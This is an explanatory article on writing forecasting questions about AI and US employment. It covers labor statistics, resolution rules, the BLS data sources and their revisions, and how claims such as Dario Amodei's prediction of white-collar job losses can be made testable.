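# How to Turn Claims About AI Job Losses Into Questions That Can Be Settled

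## What a claim about AI and jobs needs before it can be settled

Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) and employment concern how much paid work machines will take over and how many people will still have jobs afterward. Forecasters disagree widely about both. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Empiricrafting, describes the range of views. The scenario *AI 2027* lays out a year-by-year path to AI that displaces workers on a large scale. More skeptical economists expect the technology to spread slowly because firms face organizational bottlenecks and must make other investments alongside it.

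Competing claims about AI and jobs often can't be settled, even with time, because of how they are worded. For example, "AI will wipe out millions of office jobs within a few years" can't be checked because no agency publishes a count of office jobs that AI wiped out, and "a few years" has no end date. Resolving a question means giving it a final answer under rules its writer set beforehand. To write such rules for a question about jobs, the writer first needs to know what the official statistics measure.

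### Jobs, people and flows

A task is a single piece of work, such as checking an invoice. A job is a position that one person holds, and it usually includes many tasks. An occupation is a category of jobs with similar tasks, such as bookkeeper or paralegal. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey, a yearly survey of US employers, covers about 830 occupations. An AI system that does a third of a paralegal's tasks has not removed a job until an employer decides to employ fewer paralegals, and if cheaper legal work brings in more clients, the employer may want more paralegals.

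The number of jobs differs from the number of people employed. *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' report for October, presents results from two monthly surveys. The household survey counts each person once, however many jobs they hold, and includes the self-employed. The payroll survey counts a person once for each job and leaves out most of the self-employed.

A claim can also be about a stock, which is a quantity at one moment (people employed in October), or a flow, which is movement over a period (people hired or laid off during October). The flows are much larger than most people expect. In July 2026, US employers hired 5.1 million people and 5.1 million left their jobs, including 3.1 million who quit and 1.7 million who were laid off or discharged, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). The October figures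 were similar, with 5.4 million hires and 5.2 million departures, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026).

"AI will cost a million jobs" could mean a million layoffs (a flow) or a million fewer people at work (a stock). US employers lay off more than a million people in three ordinary weeks. A million fewer people at work would be 0.6% of the 163.6 million employed in October 2026, and the household survey's estimate of employment rose by almost that much, 869,000, between August and October.

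### Three rates, one loss

The household survey sorts civilians aged 16 and over who live outside prisons, nursing homes and similar institutions into three groups, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* defines. People are employed if they did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week, and some others, such as people on vacation from their jobs, also count as employed. People are unemployed if they had no job, were available for work, and made at least one active effort to find a job in the past four weeks. Reading job advertisements without answering any does not count as an active effort, but workers on temporary layoff who expect to be recalled do not need to have searched. The employed and the unemployed together make up the labor force, and everyone else is outside it.

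Suppose a town has 100 adults, of whom 60 work and 3 are looking for work. Six of the 60 lose their jobs. Two of the six start looking for new ones and four do not.

| Indicator | Formula | Before | After | US, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | unemployed ÷ labor force × 100 | 3 ÷ 63 = 4.8% | 5 ÷ 59 = 8.5% | 4.1% |
| Participation rate | labor force ÷ population × 100 | 63 ÷ 100 = 63% | 59 ÷ 100 = 59% | 61.9% |
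| Employment-to-population ratio | employed ÷ population × 100 | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% | 54 ÷ 100 = 54% | 59.3% |

Only the last row shows all six lost jobs. The participation rate reflects the four people who stopped looking but not the two who are still searching. The unemployment rate depends heavily on what people do after the layoff. If all six had kept looking, it would have been 14.3% (9 of 63). If all six had given up, it would have been 5.3% (3 of 57). If one of the original three job seekers had given up as well, it would have been 3.6% (2 of 56), lower than before the layoff even though six fewer people were working.

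Something like this happened on a small scale in the US in November 2026, when payrolls fell by 6,000 but the unemployment rate also fell, to 4.0%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributed the lower rate to people leaving the labor force, which shrank by about 178,000. The participation rate fell to 61.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Rainey quotes one economist who called the report "awesomely strong" and another who called the same report "shockingly weak". Someone who had predicted "a worse job market by November" could have been judged right based on payrolls or wrong based on the unemployment rate.

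Broader unemployment rates count some of the people the official rate leaves out. The Bureau publishes six measures, U-1 to U-6, and the official rate is U-3. U-5 adds people who want a job, are available and have searched within the past year, but not in the past four weeks. If the four who gave up in the example meet those conditions, U-5 is 9 ÷ 63, or 14.3%. People who go more than a year without searching drop out of U-5 too, which limits its use for questions about slow changes.

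U-6 also adds people who work part time but want full-time work. Under the one-hour rule, a translator who loses a full-time job and picks up five hours a week still counts as employed in every row of the table. In October 2026 the US had 4.8 million of these involuntary part-timers, and the U-6 formula gives about 7.9% for that month, nearly double the official rate.

### The parts of a question that can resolve

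The following example question has six parts, and its numbers are only illustrative. "Will the seasonally adjusted employment-to-population ratio for the US civilian population aged 16 and over be below 57.0% for December 2028, as first published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *The Employment Situation*? If the Bureau has not published a December figure by March 31, 2029, the figure for the nearest earlier month settles the question."

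- The indicator is the quantity measured, here the employment-to-population ratio. "Jobs" is not an indicator.
- The population is whom the indicator covers: which country, ages and occupations. US unemployment in October 2026 was 13.9% among teenagers and 3.6% among adult women.
- The threshold, 57.0%, separates Yes from No.
- The date fixes the month that the figure describes. A second date limits how long everyone waits for it. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, which moderators use on one of the main forecasting websites, asks for calendar dates in place of phrases such as "in the next 100 years", which later readers may struggle to place.
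- The resolution source is the publication that decides, and it needs a version. The Bureau first put payroll growth for September 2026 at 29,000, then raised it to 60,000. As Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, reported, it then cut the figure to 3,000. A question with a threshold of 25,000 would have had the answer Yes in October and November and No in December.
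- The last part is a rule for when the source fails.

Question writers tend to skip the fallback, but recent US labor statistics show why a question needs one. The federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025) for November records that nobody collected household data for October, then or afterwards. As a result, there is no US unemployment rate for October 2025, and a question about that rate can't be settled without a fallback.

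*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled, meaning they close without an answer. The researchers also had an expert resolve 100 questions written by their AI system. Three deserved annulment, all because the data were unavailable, in one case because of the US government shutdown. Three cases are too few to show how often questions about jobs fail, but such questions rely on government data more than most.

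A source can also keep publishing and still give an answer that nobody believes. The article *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the question resolved No. Unless the question writer says otherwise, Metaculus assumes that a question is about the true answer and that the named source is a means of finding it. For employment, the writer usually should say that the published figure decides the answer. Nobody can check the true number of Americans at work except through surveys, so the published figure is the only thing two people can agree on.

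A quick way to check a draft question is the clairvoyance test, which Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* credit to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question is badly worded if even someone who could see the future perfectly could not tell whether the event happened. "Will AI wipe out office work?" fails this test. For a theme like this, the guidelines recommend asking several narrow questions instead of one vague one.

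### Outcome questions and causal questions

The example question is an outcome question. It is about what a statistic will show, whatever the cause, and it does not mention AI. A causal question is about how much of a change AI produced, such as how many of the bookkeeping jobs lost by 2028 would still exist without AI.

Outcome questions are far easier to settle than causal ones because someone only has to look up a number in a table. A causal question also requires knowing what would have happened to jobs without the AI in question, which no one can observe. Researchers can estimate this, for instance by comparing occupations that use AI heavily with occupations that barely use it, but the answer then depends on the comparison they choose.

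Isolating AI's effect on jobs would be complicated even for a single month, such as November 2026. Fewer immigrants were arriving, which, as Brown notes, lowers the number of new jobs the economy needs to hold unemployment down. Investors expected another rise in interest rates. Rainey also credits investment in AI with helping manufacturing gain 13,000 jobs. Anyone counting the jobs AI eliminated that month must first decide whether to subtract the ones it created.

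One way around the difficulty is to ask what someone will conclude, such as "Will a named research group report that AI reduced US employment by at least 1%?" That question can be settled, but it is about what a document says, so a forecaster has to predict the group's methods as well as the labor market. Asking whether a company will blame AI for its layoffs is even less reliable. Metaculus' checklist warns against questions that depend on a person or group using particular words, because people under pressure choose vague ones.

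Outcome questions do not establish cause. Bookkeeping employment could fall below a threshold because of a recession, and someone who bet that AI would reduce it would still win. The Empiricrafting essay acknowledges that contracts on official job counts would not identify AI's effect, which affects the forecast only to the extent that AI changes employment. That is good enough for a student choosing a career, since she mainly needs to know whether the jobs will exist. Two economists arguing about the cause could still disagree after the job count was known.

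### Four tests for a contract

The essay is about prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price is a rough probability of that event. Its appendix gives four tests for a workable contract.

The first requirement is verifiability, which means that anyone can check the result objectively. The essay gives "By 2030, will AI have caused Cheerios sales to double?" as an example of a question that fails. Sales figures exist, but no record separates AI's share of the increase from that of other causes. Questions about job losses "caused by AI" fail for the same reason, but anyone can check whether official employment in a given occupation is below a given number.

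To be stable, a series must keep being published, with the same method, for the life of the contract. The essay rates the Bureau's unemployment and participation figures "highly stable" and rules out anything that depends on one company's voluntary disclosure. That rating is too high for the Bureau's figures, and the missing October data is only part of the reason. *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics report for February, introduced new population estimates that lowered the participation rate by 0.4 percentage points and the employment-to-population ratio by 0.5. These drops came from counting fewer men aged 25 to 54 and more women over 65, not from job losses. A question on whether participation would be below 62.2% in February 2026 would have resolved Yes, at 62.0%. Under the old population estimates, the rate would have been about 62.4% and the question would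 have resolved No.

The same update can mislead a careful reader of the news. Rainey reports that the labor force shrank by 1 million in the year to November 2026, but the update alone lowered the estimate by 1.4 million. The Bureau advises removing the update's effect when comparing figures from before and after it, and doing so shows that the labor force grew by roughly 350,000.

The update did not change the unemployment rate. Question writers therefore face an awkward choice, because the ratio that reflects every lost job can also shift by half a point when population estimates are revised. The sample question needs another clause telling the resolver to remove the published effect of any population update between the day of writing and December 2028.

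The larger the quantity a question measures, the harder it is to manipulate. The essay argues that a trader with a few million dollars could distort the sales of one product or the headcount of a small firm, but not national employment in a major occupation.

The fourth test, attention, is whether enough people care to trade. Unlike the other tests, it isn't needed for a question to resolve, so two colleagues with a $50 bet can ignore it. But a market price carries little information when few people have put work or money behind it. By the essay's account, unemployment contracts have failed this test so far, for reasons its authors consider fixable. Distant resolution dates further discourage trading, since traders who lock up money for five years want at least the interest they could have earned safely elsewhere. The essay also describes Metaculus' labor contests as small, with weak incentives.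 A Metaculus employee objected in the comments that its Labor Automation Tournament has a $35,000 prize pool, $30,000 of it for accuracy, and a team of paid forecasters.

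## Rewriting a public claim as a testable question

One of the most repeated predictions about AI and jobs comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It first appeared on May 28, 2025, in *Behind the Curtain*, an Axios column based on an interview with him. According to the column, AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and unemployment could rise to 10–20%, "in the next one to five years".

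Amodei's claim is more precise than most claims about AI job losses because it includes a size, a group of jobs and a range of dates. But two people could agree on every statistic published by 2030 and still disagree about whether he was right.

### The original wording and its later versions

A question writer should start from what the speaker said, which often differs from what people remember. The famous sentence is the reporters' paraphrase. The closest direct quotation from Amodei describes a future in which the economy grows by 10% a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs", which the column calls one very possible scenario. Amodei presumably meant the unemployment rate, since about 41% of Americans aged 16 and over already have no job.

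His later versions differ from the first. On the television program *60 Minutes* in November 2025, he spoke about entry-level consultants, lawyers and financial analysts (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). In a January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI "will disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. This wording replaced "could" with the stronger "will", but it also replaced "wipe out" with the much weaker "disrupt". The quoted sentence has no unemployment figure.

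By May 2026, Amodei was describing how automation could leave jobs in place. If AI does 90% of a job, he told reporters, the remaining 10% expands to fill the worker's time. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports his caveat that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption". A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei saw a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" but gave no share, rate or date. In the summary of its policy proposals, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic concedes about displacement that "we cannot say how much".

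Journalists changed the claim further:

- On the day of the original interview, Morris (2025) shortened "one to five years" to "within five years" and presented the job cuts as the cause of the unemployment.
- Fortune (2026) reported that the jobs "will be eliminated", where the January essay has "disrupt".
- SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches tool to monitor jobs lost to AI systems* (2026) enlarged half of entry-level white-collar jobs to all of them.
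- Ishtiaque (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs*, left "entry-level" out of the headline.
- Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, went the other way, with AI replacing "some" entry-level jobs, a prediction that is very hard to get wrong.

These differences amount to tens of millions of jobs. ITIF's *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026), an article from a Washington technology policy think tank, puts entry-level white-collar jobs at less than 15% of the US labor force. With a labor force of about 171 million, that is at most 25.6 million jobs, and half of that is 12.8 million. White-collar work as a whole is far larger. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts "knowledge workers" at 62.2% of all workers, or about 102 million people, so Ishtiaque's headline implies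 a loss of about 51 million jobs.

### Seven choices

A question writer first has to decide whose jobs count. No US statistic has a category called "entry-level white-collar". The writer can approximate it by age, years of experience or job title, but each measure leaves some people out. An age limit, for example, would exclude a 45-year-old who has just retrained as a paralegal. The question also needs to name a country, and the US is a fair reading because the Axios column is mostly about the US.

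A testable question also has to distinguish posts abolished from the net change in employment. If employers abolish 100 junior analyst posts and create 80 junior posts checking the work of AI systems, employment falls by only 20. "Wipe out" better describes the 100 abolished posts, while official statistics mostly measure the net change. "Disrupt" may describe neither, since in Amodei's May 2026 example, AI disrupts every job in an occupation without eliminating any.

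The third choice is whether to compare with a past date or with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, models wages under different scenarios for 2030. In the most extreme one, wages in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) are 11.5% below where they would be without AI, but only slightly below their mid-2026 level, because without AI they would have grown. In that scenario, the answer to "Will AI cut office workers' pay by 10%?" is Yes if the comparison is with the counterfactual and No if it is with mid-2026.

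A claim can also be about the number of jobs or about their share of the total. If a law firm with 20 juniors among 100 lawyers grows to 200 lawyers and keeps the same 20 juniors, the junior share falls from 20% to 10%, even though no junior has lost a job.

The writer must then decide whether a single month at the threshold is enough for a Yes. US unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020 but averaged only about 8% for the year. A question with a 10% threshold would have resolved Yes if any single month counted, but No if it used the yearly average. Someone warning of a lasting change to the economy probably means the average.

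"One to five years" from May 2025 runs from May 2026 to May 2030. The early end has passed, with unemployment at 4.2% in June 2026. Judging the claim in May 2030 gives Amodei the benefit of the doubt, but the deadline should not move when the claim is repeated, or the question may never be settled. The January 2026 essay repeats "1–5 years", which would move the deadline to January 2031, and counting from Puri's November 2026 headline would move it to November 2031.

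The last choice is the probability, which Amodei did not give. "Could" is compatible with a 5% chance or a 60% chance, so he will not have been wrong if nothing happens by 2030. By contrast, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, considered a drop in the number of white-collar workers almost certain within five years but did not say how big it would be (Fortune, 2025). When a speaker gives no probability, a question writer should record that and ask forecasters for theirs rather than make one up.

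Warnings are also hard to test because people may act on them. Amodei writes that he has spoken about job losses so that governments and companies can respond. If they respond well and the losses never come, he can reasonably say that the warning worked. A question that tests whether the losses would come without a response would have to count only if governments make no major policy change, and whoever writes it would have to define "major".

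### Four readings, three imaginary economies

Suppose the US had 25 million entry-level white-collar jobs in May 2025. The table shows how four readings of Amodei's claim apply to three invented versions of May 2030. In the first, employers eliminate many jobs and create nearly as many. In the second, a recession largely unrelated to AI causes layoffs throughout the economy. In the third, employers eliminate jobs and create few new ones, but many of the people affected find other kinds of work.

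| Reading | Fast turnover | Recession | Few new posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers abolish at least half of the 2025 posts | 14 million, 56%: Yes | 6 million, 24%: No | 14 million, 56%: Yes |
| The number of such jobs is at least 50% lower than in May 2025 | 21 million, down 16%: No | 20 million, down 20%: No | 13 million, down 48%: No |
| The number is at least 50% lower than it would be without AI | 21 against 27 million, down 22%: No | 20 against 21 million, down 5%: No | 13 against 27 million, down 52%: Yes |
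| Unemployment reaches 10% | 5%: No | 11%: Yes | 8%: No |

In each of these economies, Amodei's supporters could point to a Yes and his critics to a No. The second reading is the easiest to look up once somebody has defined the group, and under it the claim fails in all three economies. The third is probably closest to what people argue about, but nobody can observe the 27 million.

The two halves of the claim are also less consistent than they seem. Raising unemployment from 4.1% to 10% would take about 10 million more people looking for work, so 79% of the 12.8 million who would lose entry-level jobs would have to be still searching at the same time. Raising it to 20% would take 27 million, over twice the number of lost jobs. That would require heavy losses outside entry-level office work, so the entry-level cuts could not by themselves push unemployment as high as 20%, as they do in Morris's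 version.

Unemployment could also rise as claimed without half of entry-level jobs disappearing. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, unemployment is 11.9% at the start of 2030 and cognitive employment is 21.5% lower than in mid-2026, a loss of about 22 million jobs. If the losses were spread evenly, entry-level jobs would also fall by about a fifth. They would fall by half only if they accounted for 58% of the losses, though they are at most a quarter of cognitive jobs. The model does not separate junior from senior workers, so it doesn't show which of these would happen.

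Amodei's two numbers therefore need separate questions, and a fair test of the whole claim needs several.

### A scenario, a worry and a denial

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published a fictional memo from June 2028, in which US unemployment has reached 10.2%. That claim can easily be rewritten as a question: "Will the US unemployment rate for May 2028, as first published, be 10.2% or higher?" The month has to be May because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes each month's figure early in the following month. The decimal makes the memo sound like a real news report, but a threshold of 10% would work just as well.

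An answer of No would prove little, because a scenario describes what might follow from certain assumptions and need not be a forecast. Korinek and colleagues write that their scenarios "are not predictions" and attach no probabilities to them. Jassem (2026) still based the headline *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* on the extreme scenario. Some of the economists who reviewed the model considered that scenario closer to a thought experiment.

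Scenarios are more useful for choosing what to measure. The three in the model give unemployment rates of 3.9%, 4.6% and 11.9% in 2030. A threshold of 8% would separate the extreme case from the others, but the first two are only 0.7 points apart, a difference that could easily have other causes. Cognitive employment separates those two better, because it falls by 0.5% in the first and 3.9% in the second, a gap of about 3.5 million jobs. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so forecasters would learn very little about which one they are in from a question that closes that year.

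Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, made a narrower claim in 2026. He worried that when that year's college graduates started work, there could be "the highest unemployment rate among them in years—even without a recession". Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this claim with US household survey data, which required most of the choices above. They defined recent graduates as people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree is a bachelor's and who are no longer studying. They looked at June, July and August, when unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers, because a comparison with the spring would have shown a rise in almost any year. They also tried a broader measure that includes graduates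 who want a job but are not searching, which added nearly two percentage points to the rate.

Fairlie and Wu found no spike in summer 2026 by either measure. This counts against Fink's worry but doesn't rule out a spike among the newest graduates. He was talking about one graduating class, and people aged 22 to 25 come from about four. If unemployment doubled from 8% to 16% among the newest graduates and they made up a quarter of the group, the group's rate would rise by only two points. The phrase "in years", on the other hand, makes the claim easy to satisfy, because a rate one tenth of a point above the previous four summers would make it true without being cause for alarm.

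Skeptics also need to set thresholds. Fairlie and Wu quote Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Taken literally, his claim would be false if AI eliminated even one job, which can't be what he meant. To make it testable, he would have to name the smallest loss that would change his mind.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the scenario model, came closer to a testable denial in July 2026. Lichtenberg reported that McCrory did not expect unemployment to be "noticeably higher a year from now", then added "at least not because of AI". If half a percentage point counts as noticeable, the first part becomes "Will the US unemployment rate be at least half a percentage point higher in July 2027 than in July 2026?" The second part adds a question about cause, because unemployment could reach 7%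 and McCrory could still be right if AI wasn't responsible for the rise. Anyone betting with him should agree beforehand on whether the bet includes that qualification.

The size of the threshold can decide who wins. In the model's middle scenario, AI raises unemployment by 0.8 percentage points and the economy has about 4 million fewer cognitive jobs than in mid-2026. A skeptic who had said that AI would not add a full point to unemployment would win, while one who had said that office employment would not fall by 3% would lose. Some disagreements disappear at this stage because both sides could be right. For example, ITIF answers Amodei partly by arguing that losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs would be manageable, since that is under 7.5% of the labor force.

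### Two ways a precise question goes wrong

A clear question can still be a bad test, for instance when an answer can fit the wording but miss the intent. Suppose the question is "Will the number of Americans employed as computer programmers halve by 2030?" If employers give the same people the title "software developer", the count could halve without anyone losing work. A clause about reclassification would help, or the writer could count the two occupations together.

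The same fault can produce a false No. "Will US layoffs exceed 3 million in any month before June 2030?" could resolve No even if Amodei's claim came true, because Axios described employers who first stop opening new jobs and stop replacing people who leave. A company can greatly reduce its junior staff this way without laying anyone off. Anthropic notes that people may also keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse, which an unemployment question could miss.

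The other fault is that the answer depends mostly on something irrelevant. If someone in 2019 had asked whether automation would be followed by 10% unemployment before the end of 2020, the pandemic would have made the answer Yes. A good indicator should usually give a Yes when the event of interest happens and a No when it doesn't. Unemployment is poor at giving a No because recessions raise it too.

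Suppose, for illustration, there is a 5% chance that AI displaces workers on the scale Amodei described by 2030, and a 90% chance that unemployment would then pass 10%. Suppose also that, without that displacement, there is a 6% chance that a recession or another shock pushes unemployment past 10%. The probability of a Yes is then 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.06, or 10.2%. Only 4.5 points of that come from AI, so a Yes would more likely than not have another cause, and a forecaster could do well on this question by studying recessions and ignoring AI.

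One fix is to make the question conditional, so that it counts only if the economy is larger than a year earlier. If that cuts the 6% to 1% and leaves the AI cases alone, AI accounts for about 83% of the probability of a Yes. The question would still cover Amodei's scenario of 10% growth with 20% out of work, and the extreme scenario, in which the economy grows by 15% a year. But it would exclude a future in which AI puts people out of work, they spend less, and the economy shrinks as a result. Korinek and colleagues leave that feedback out of their model. A writer who thinks it likely should drop the condition and accept that an ordinary recession might decide the question.

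## Official counts of jobs, unemployment and pay

Most questions about AI and American jobs will be settled using one of four official sources: the monthly household survey (the Current Population Survey, or CPS), the monthly payroll survey, a quarterly count from unemployment-insurance records, or the yearly OEWS survey of occupations. The monthly surveys are quick but noisy, while the OEWS survey is the most detailed and the slowest.

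| | Household survey (CPS) | Payroll survey | Unemployment-insurance count | OEWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can settle questions about | Unemployment, participation, age groups | Total jobs, industries | Total jobs, industries, counties | Occupations |
| Sample | About 60,000 households | About 119,000 employers, with 26% of jobs | Nearly all employers, with 97% of jobs | 1.1 million workplaces over three years, with 57% of jobs |
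| Frequency | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly | Yearly |
| Delay | About 3 weeks | About 3 weeks | About 5 months | About a year |
| Usual revision | Small, once a year | Twice in the next two months, then yearly by 0.2% on average | Small, as late reports arrive | Rare |
| Sampling error (90% confidence) | 0.2 to 0.3 points on the monthly change in unemployment | 122,000 on the monthly change in jobs | None | Varies by occupation |
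| Latest figure | 4.0% unemployment, November 2026 | 6,000 fewer jobs, November 2026 | 79,000 fewer jobs in March 2026 than the payroll survey estimated | Average yearly pay of $69,770, May 2025 |

### Noise in the monthly figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change in payrolls as statistically significant only if it reaches about 122,000. The estimate for November 2026 was a loss of 6,000, so the true change was probably between a loss of 128,000 and a gain of 116,000. The gain of 90,000 that economists had expected is also within that range. *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (PBS News, 2026) reports the estimate correctly, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish that employers cut any jobs. The fall in unemployment from 4.1% to 4.0% was also too small to distinguish from chance.

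The household survey is much worse than the payroll survey at measuring total employment. A monthly change in its employment estimate has to be about 650,000 to be statistically significant, over five times the threshold for the payroll survey. Questions about total jobs should therefore normally use the payroll survey. Questions about unemployment, the self-employed or particular age groups should use the household survey.

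Payroll figures also change after publication. *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, tracks the revisions to the estimate for July 2023. The Bureau first reported a gain of 187,000 jobs, then revised it to 157,000, 236,000, 184,000 and, by February 2025, 148,000. The early revisions happen because many employers report late. In 2024, about 60% of participating employers reported in time for the first estimate and about 90% in time for the third.

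The Bureau aims to keep these monthly revisions within 0.1% of total employment in at least ten months of the year. A revision of 0.1% is about 160,000 jobs, more than three times the average monthly gain of 48,000 in the year before October 2026.

Once a year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects its payroll survey estimates using unemployment-insurance records. The February 2026 correction lowered the estimate for March 2025 by 0.5%, or 862,000 jobs before seasonal adjustment. That is more jobs than employers added in the year before October 2026. The next correction should be smaller, because in August 2026 the Bureau put the preliminary correction for March 2026 at 79,000 jobs.

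New firms are one reason for large corrections. They take time to enter the sample, so the Bureau uses a model that relies heavily on past patterns to estimate the jobs they create minus the jobs lost when firms close. GAO notes that the model works well in stable conditions but less well when the economy changes suddenly, as in the recession of 2007 to 2009. If AI caused many firms to close within a few months, the first payroll figures would probably be less reliable than usual.

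The Bureau also publishes the unemployment-insurance records separately, as the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages. These records have no sampling error, although employers can still make reporting mistakes. They show where people work and in which industry, but not their occupation, so they could settle a question about the number of jobs at accounting firms but not one about the number of accountants.

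### Fewer replies and a missing month

Response rates fell between 2015 and 2025 from 87% to 69% for the household survey and from 62% to 42% for the payroll survey, according to GAO. In April 2025 the Bureau relaxed its precision standard for the unemployment rate, raising the smallest monthly change that must be statistically significant from 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

A smaller sample makes the figures noisier, but bias is the more serious risk. If unemployed people became less likely to answer than people with jobs, the published rate would be too low every month, and averaging over a year would not correct it. The studies GAO reviewed found little such bias in the unemployment rate, but none of them covers the years after 2021, so most of the evidence comes from before anyone would expect AI to affect jobs.

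The Bureau has also stopped publishing some detailed series, such as employment in breakfast cereal manufacturing, because too few employers respond. The narrower the industry in a question, the more likely it is that the series needed to settle it will be discontinued before the deadline.

Another change is due in 2027, when households should be able to answer the CPS online, though funding problems may delay this. Five of the experts GAO interviewed warned that people may answer differently online than they do to an interviewer, which would make figures from before and after the change harder to compare. A question that compares 2026 with 2028 could have this problem.

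The 2025 government shutdown did more damage than the loss of one month's unemployment rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* lists several other effects:

- The household survey has no estimates for the fourth quarter of 2025, because a third of the data is missing.
- The yearly averages for 2025 cover 11 months, so they are not strictly comparable with other years.
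- The response rate in November 2025 was 64.0%, the lowest on record.
- Unemployment had to change by 0.26 points between September and November to be significant, compared with 0.21 points for an ordinary month just before the shutdown.

The payroll survey does have a figure for October 2025, a loss of 140,000 jobs, because employers could still check their records for that month. Households would have had to remember whether they had looked for work in a particular week.

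### Employment by occupation

Claims about AI often concern particular occupations, such as programmers, paralegals or translators. The household survey asks people what they do, but its sample is too small for most single occupations. The roughly 41,000 households that respond contain perhaps 50,000 workers. An occupation with 300,000 people would account for about 90 of them, and an estimate from so few people can easily be 17% too high or too low by chance.

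OEWS has a far larger sample, and *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* proposes it for settling contracts on occupations. The essay calls these data "highly stable" too, but the Bureau discourages using OEWS to study change over time in its *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Frequently Asked Questions*, mainly because of changes in occupational definitions and the way the survey pools its data.

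The Bureau surveys a new group of workplaces, called a panel, every six months. Each yearly estimate combines six panels, so the May 2023 estimate used data going back to November 2020. Every year two new panels replace the two oldest.

Suppose employers suddenly cut the number of workers in an occupation by 30% in the summer of 2026, from 300,000 to 210,000. If all six panels count equally, the published figures fall by only 30,000 each year, a third of the actual cut.

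| Estimate for | Panels from before the cut | Panels from after the cut | Published figure | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 6 | 0 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| May 2027 | 4 | 2 | 270,000 | 210,000 |
| May 2028 | 2 | 4 | 240,000 | 210,000 |
| May 2029 | 0 | 6 | 210,000 | 210,000 |

If employment fell by 30% shortly after May 2026, a question on whether it would be at least 25% lower in May 2028 than in May 2026 would still resolve No under OEWS, because its estimates pool three years of survey data. One forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* points out that employment of photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though their technology was nearly obsolete. If that figure comes from OEWS, the pooling may account for some of the slowness.

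The table simplifies the actual method. The Bureau adjusts each workplace's total employment to recent unemployment-insurance records, then uses the pooled panels to estimate how many of those workers are in each occupation. If an entire industry shrinks, OEWS should reflect that fairly quickly. But if an insurer keeps the same number of staff and replaces half its claims clerks with engineers, the change appears only as new panels come in. Many predictions about AI involve this kind of shift between occupations, which OEWS is slowest to detect.

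The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey can settle a question because it publishes a number anyone can look up. It works best for comparisons over at least three years, since two estimates three years apart have no survey panels in common. It leaves out the self-employed, so if a translator lost a staff job and went freelance, it would record only the lost job. It also has no data on age or experience, so it can't isolate entry-level jobs.

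### When the definition of an occupation changes

Federal agencies sort workers using the Standard Occupational Classification, whose 2018 version has 867 detailed occupations. Earlier versions date from 2000 and 2010, so the classification may well be revised again before a question that runs into the 2030s is settled.

A revision to the occupational classification can leave an occupation with no earlier figures. "Data scientist" became a separate occupation in the 2018 version, and OEWS has no figures for it before May 2021. A revision can also change who is counted under an existing name. In 2010 the category for market research analysts expanded to include people who create marketing campaigns, whether or not they do any market research. Someone comparing 2009 with 2012 would have seen growth that came partly from the new definition.

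Each OEWS estimate combines three years of data, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics needs three years to switch completely to a new version of the occupational classification. The May 2019 and May 2020 estimates mix the 2010 and 2018 versions, which makes them poor starting points for a comparison.

Some workers may change category even when the definitions stay the same. The classification is based on the work people do, not their job titles, so calling a programmer a "software developer" should not by itself change the count. But when a job fits two occupations, it belongs in the one that requires more skill. If AI takes over a bookkeeper's data entry and she does an accountant's work instead, OEWS could record one bookkeeper fewer and one accountant more, even though nobody was hired or laid off.

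Statisticians repair a broken series with a crosswalk, a table that matches old categories to new ones. This is easy when two occupations merge, because they can add the old counts, but harder when one occupation splits.

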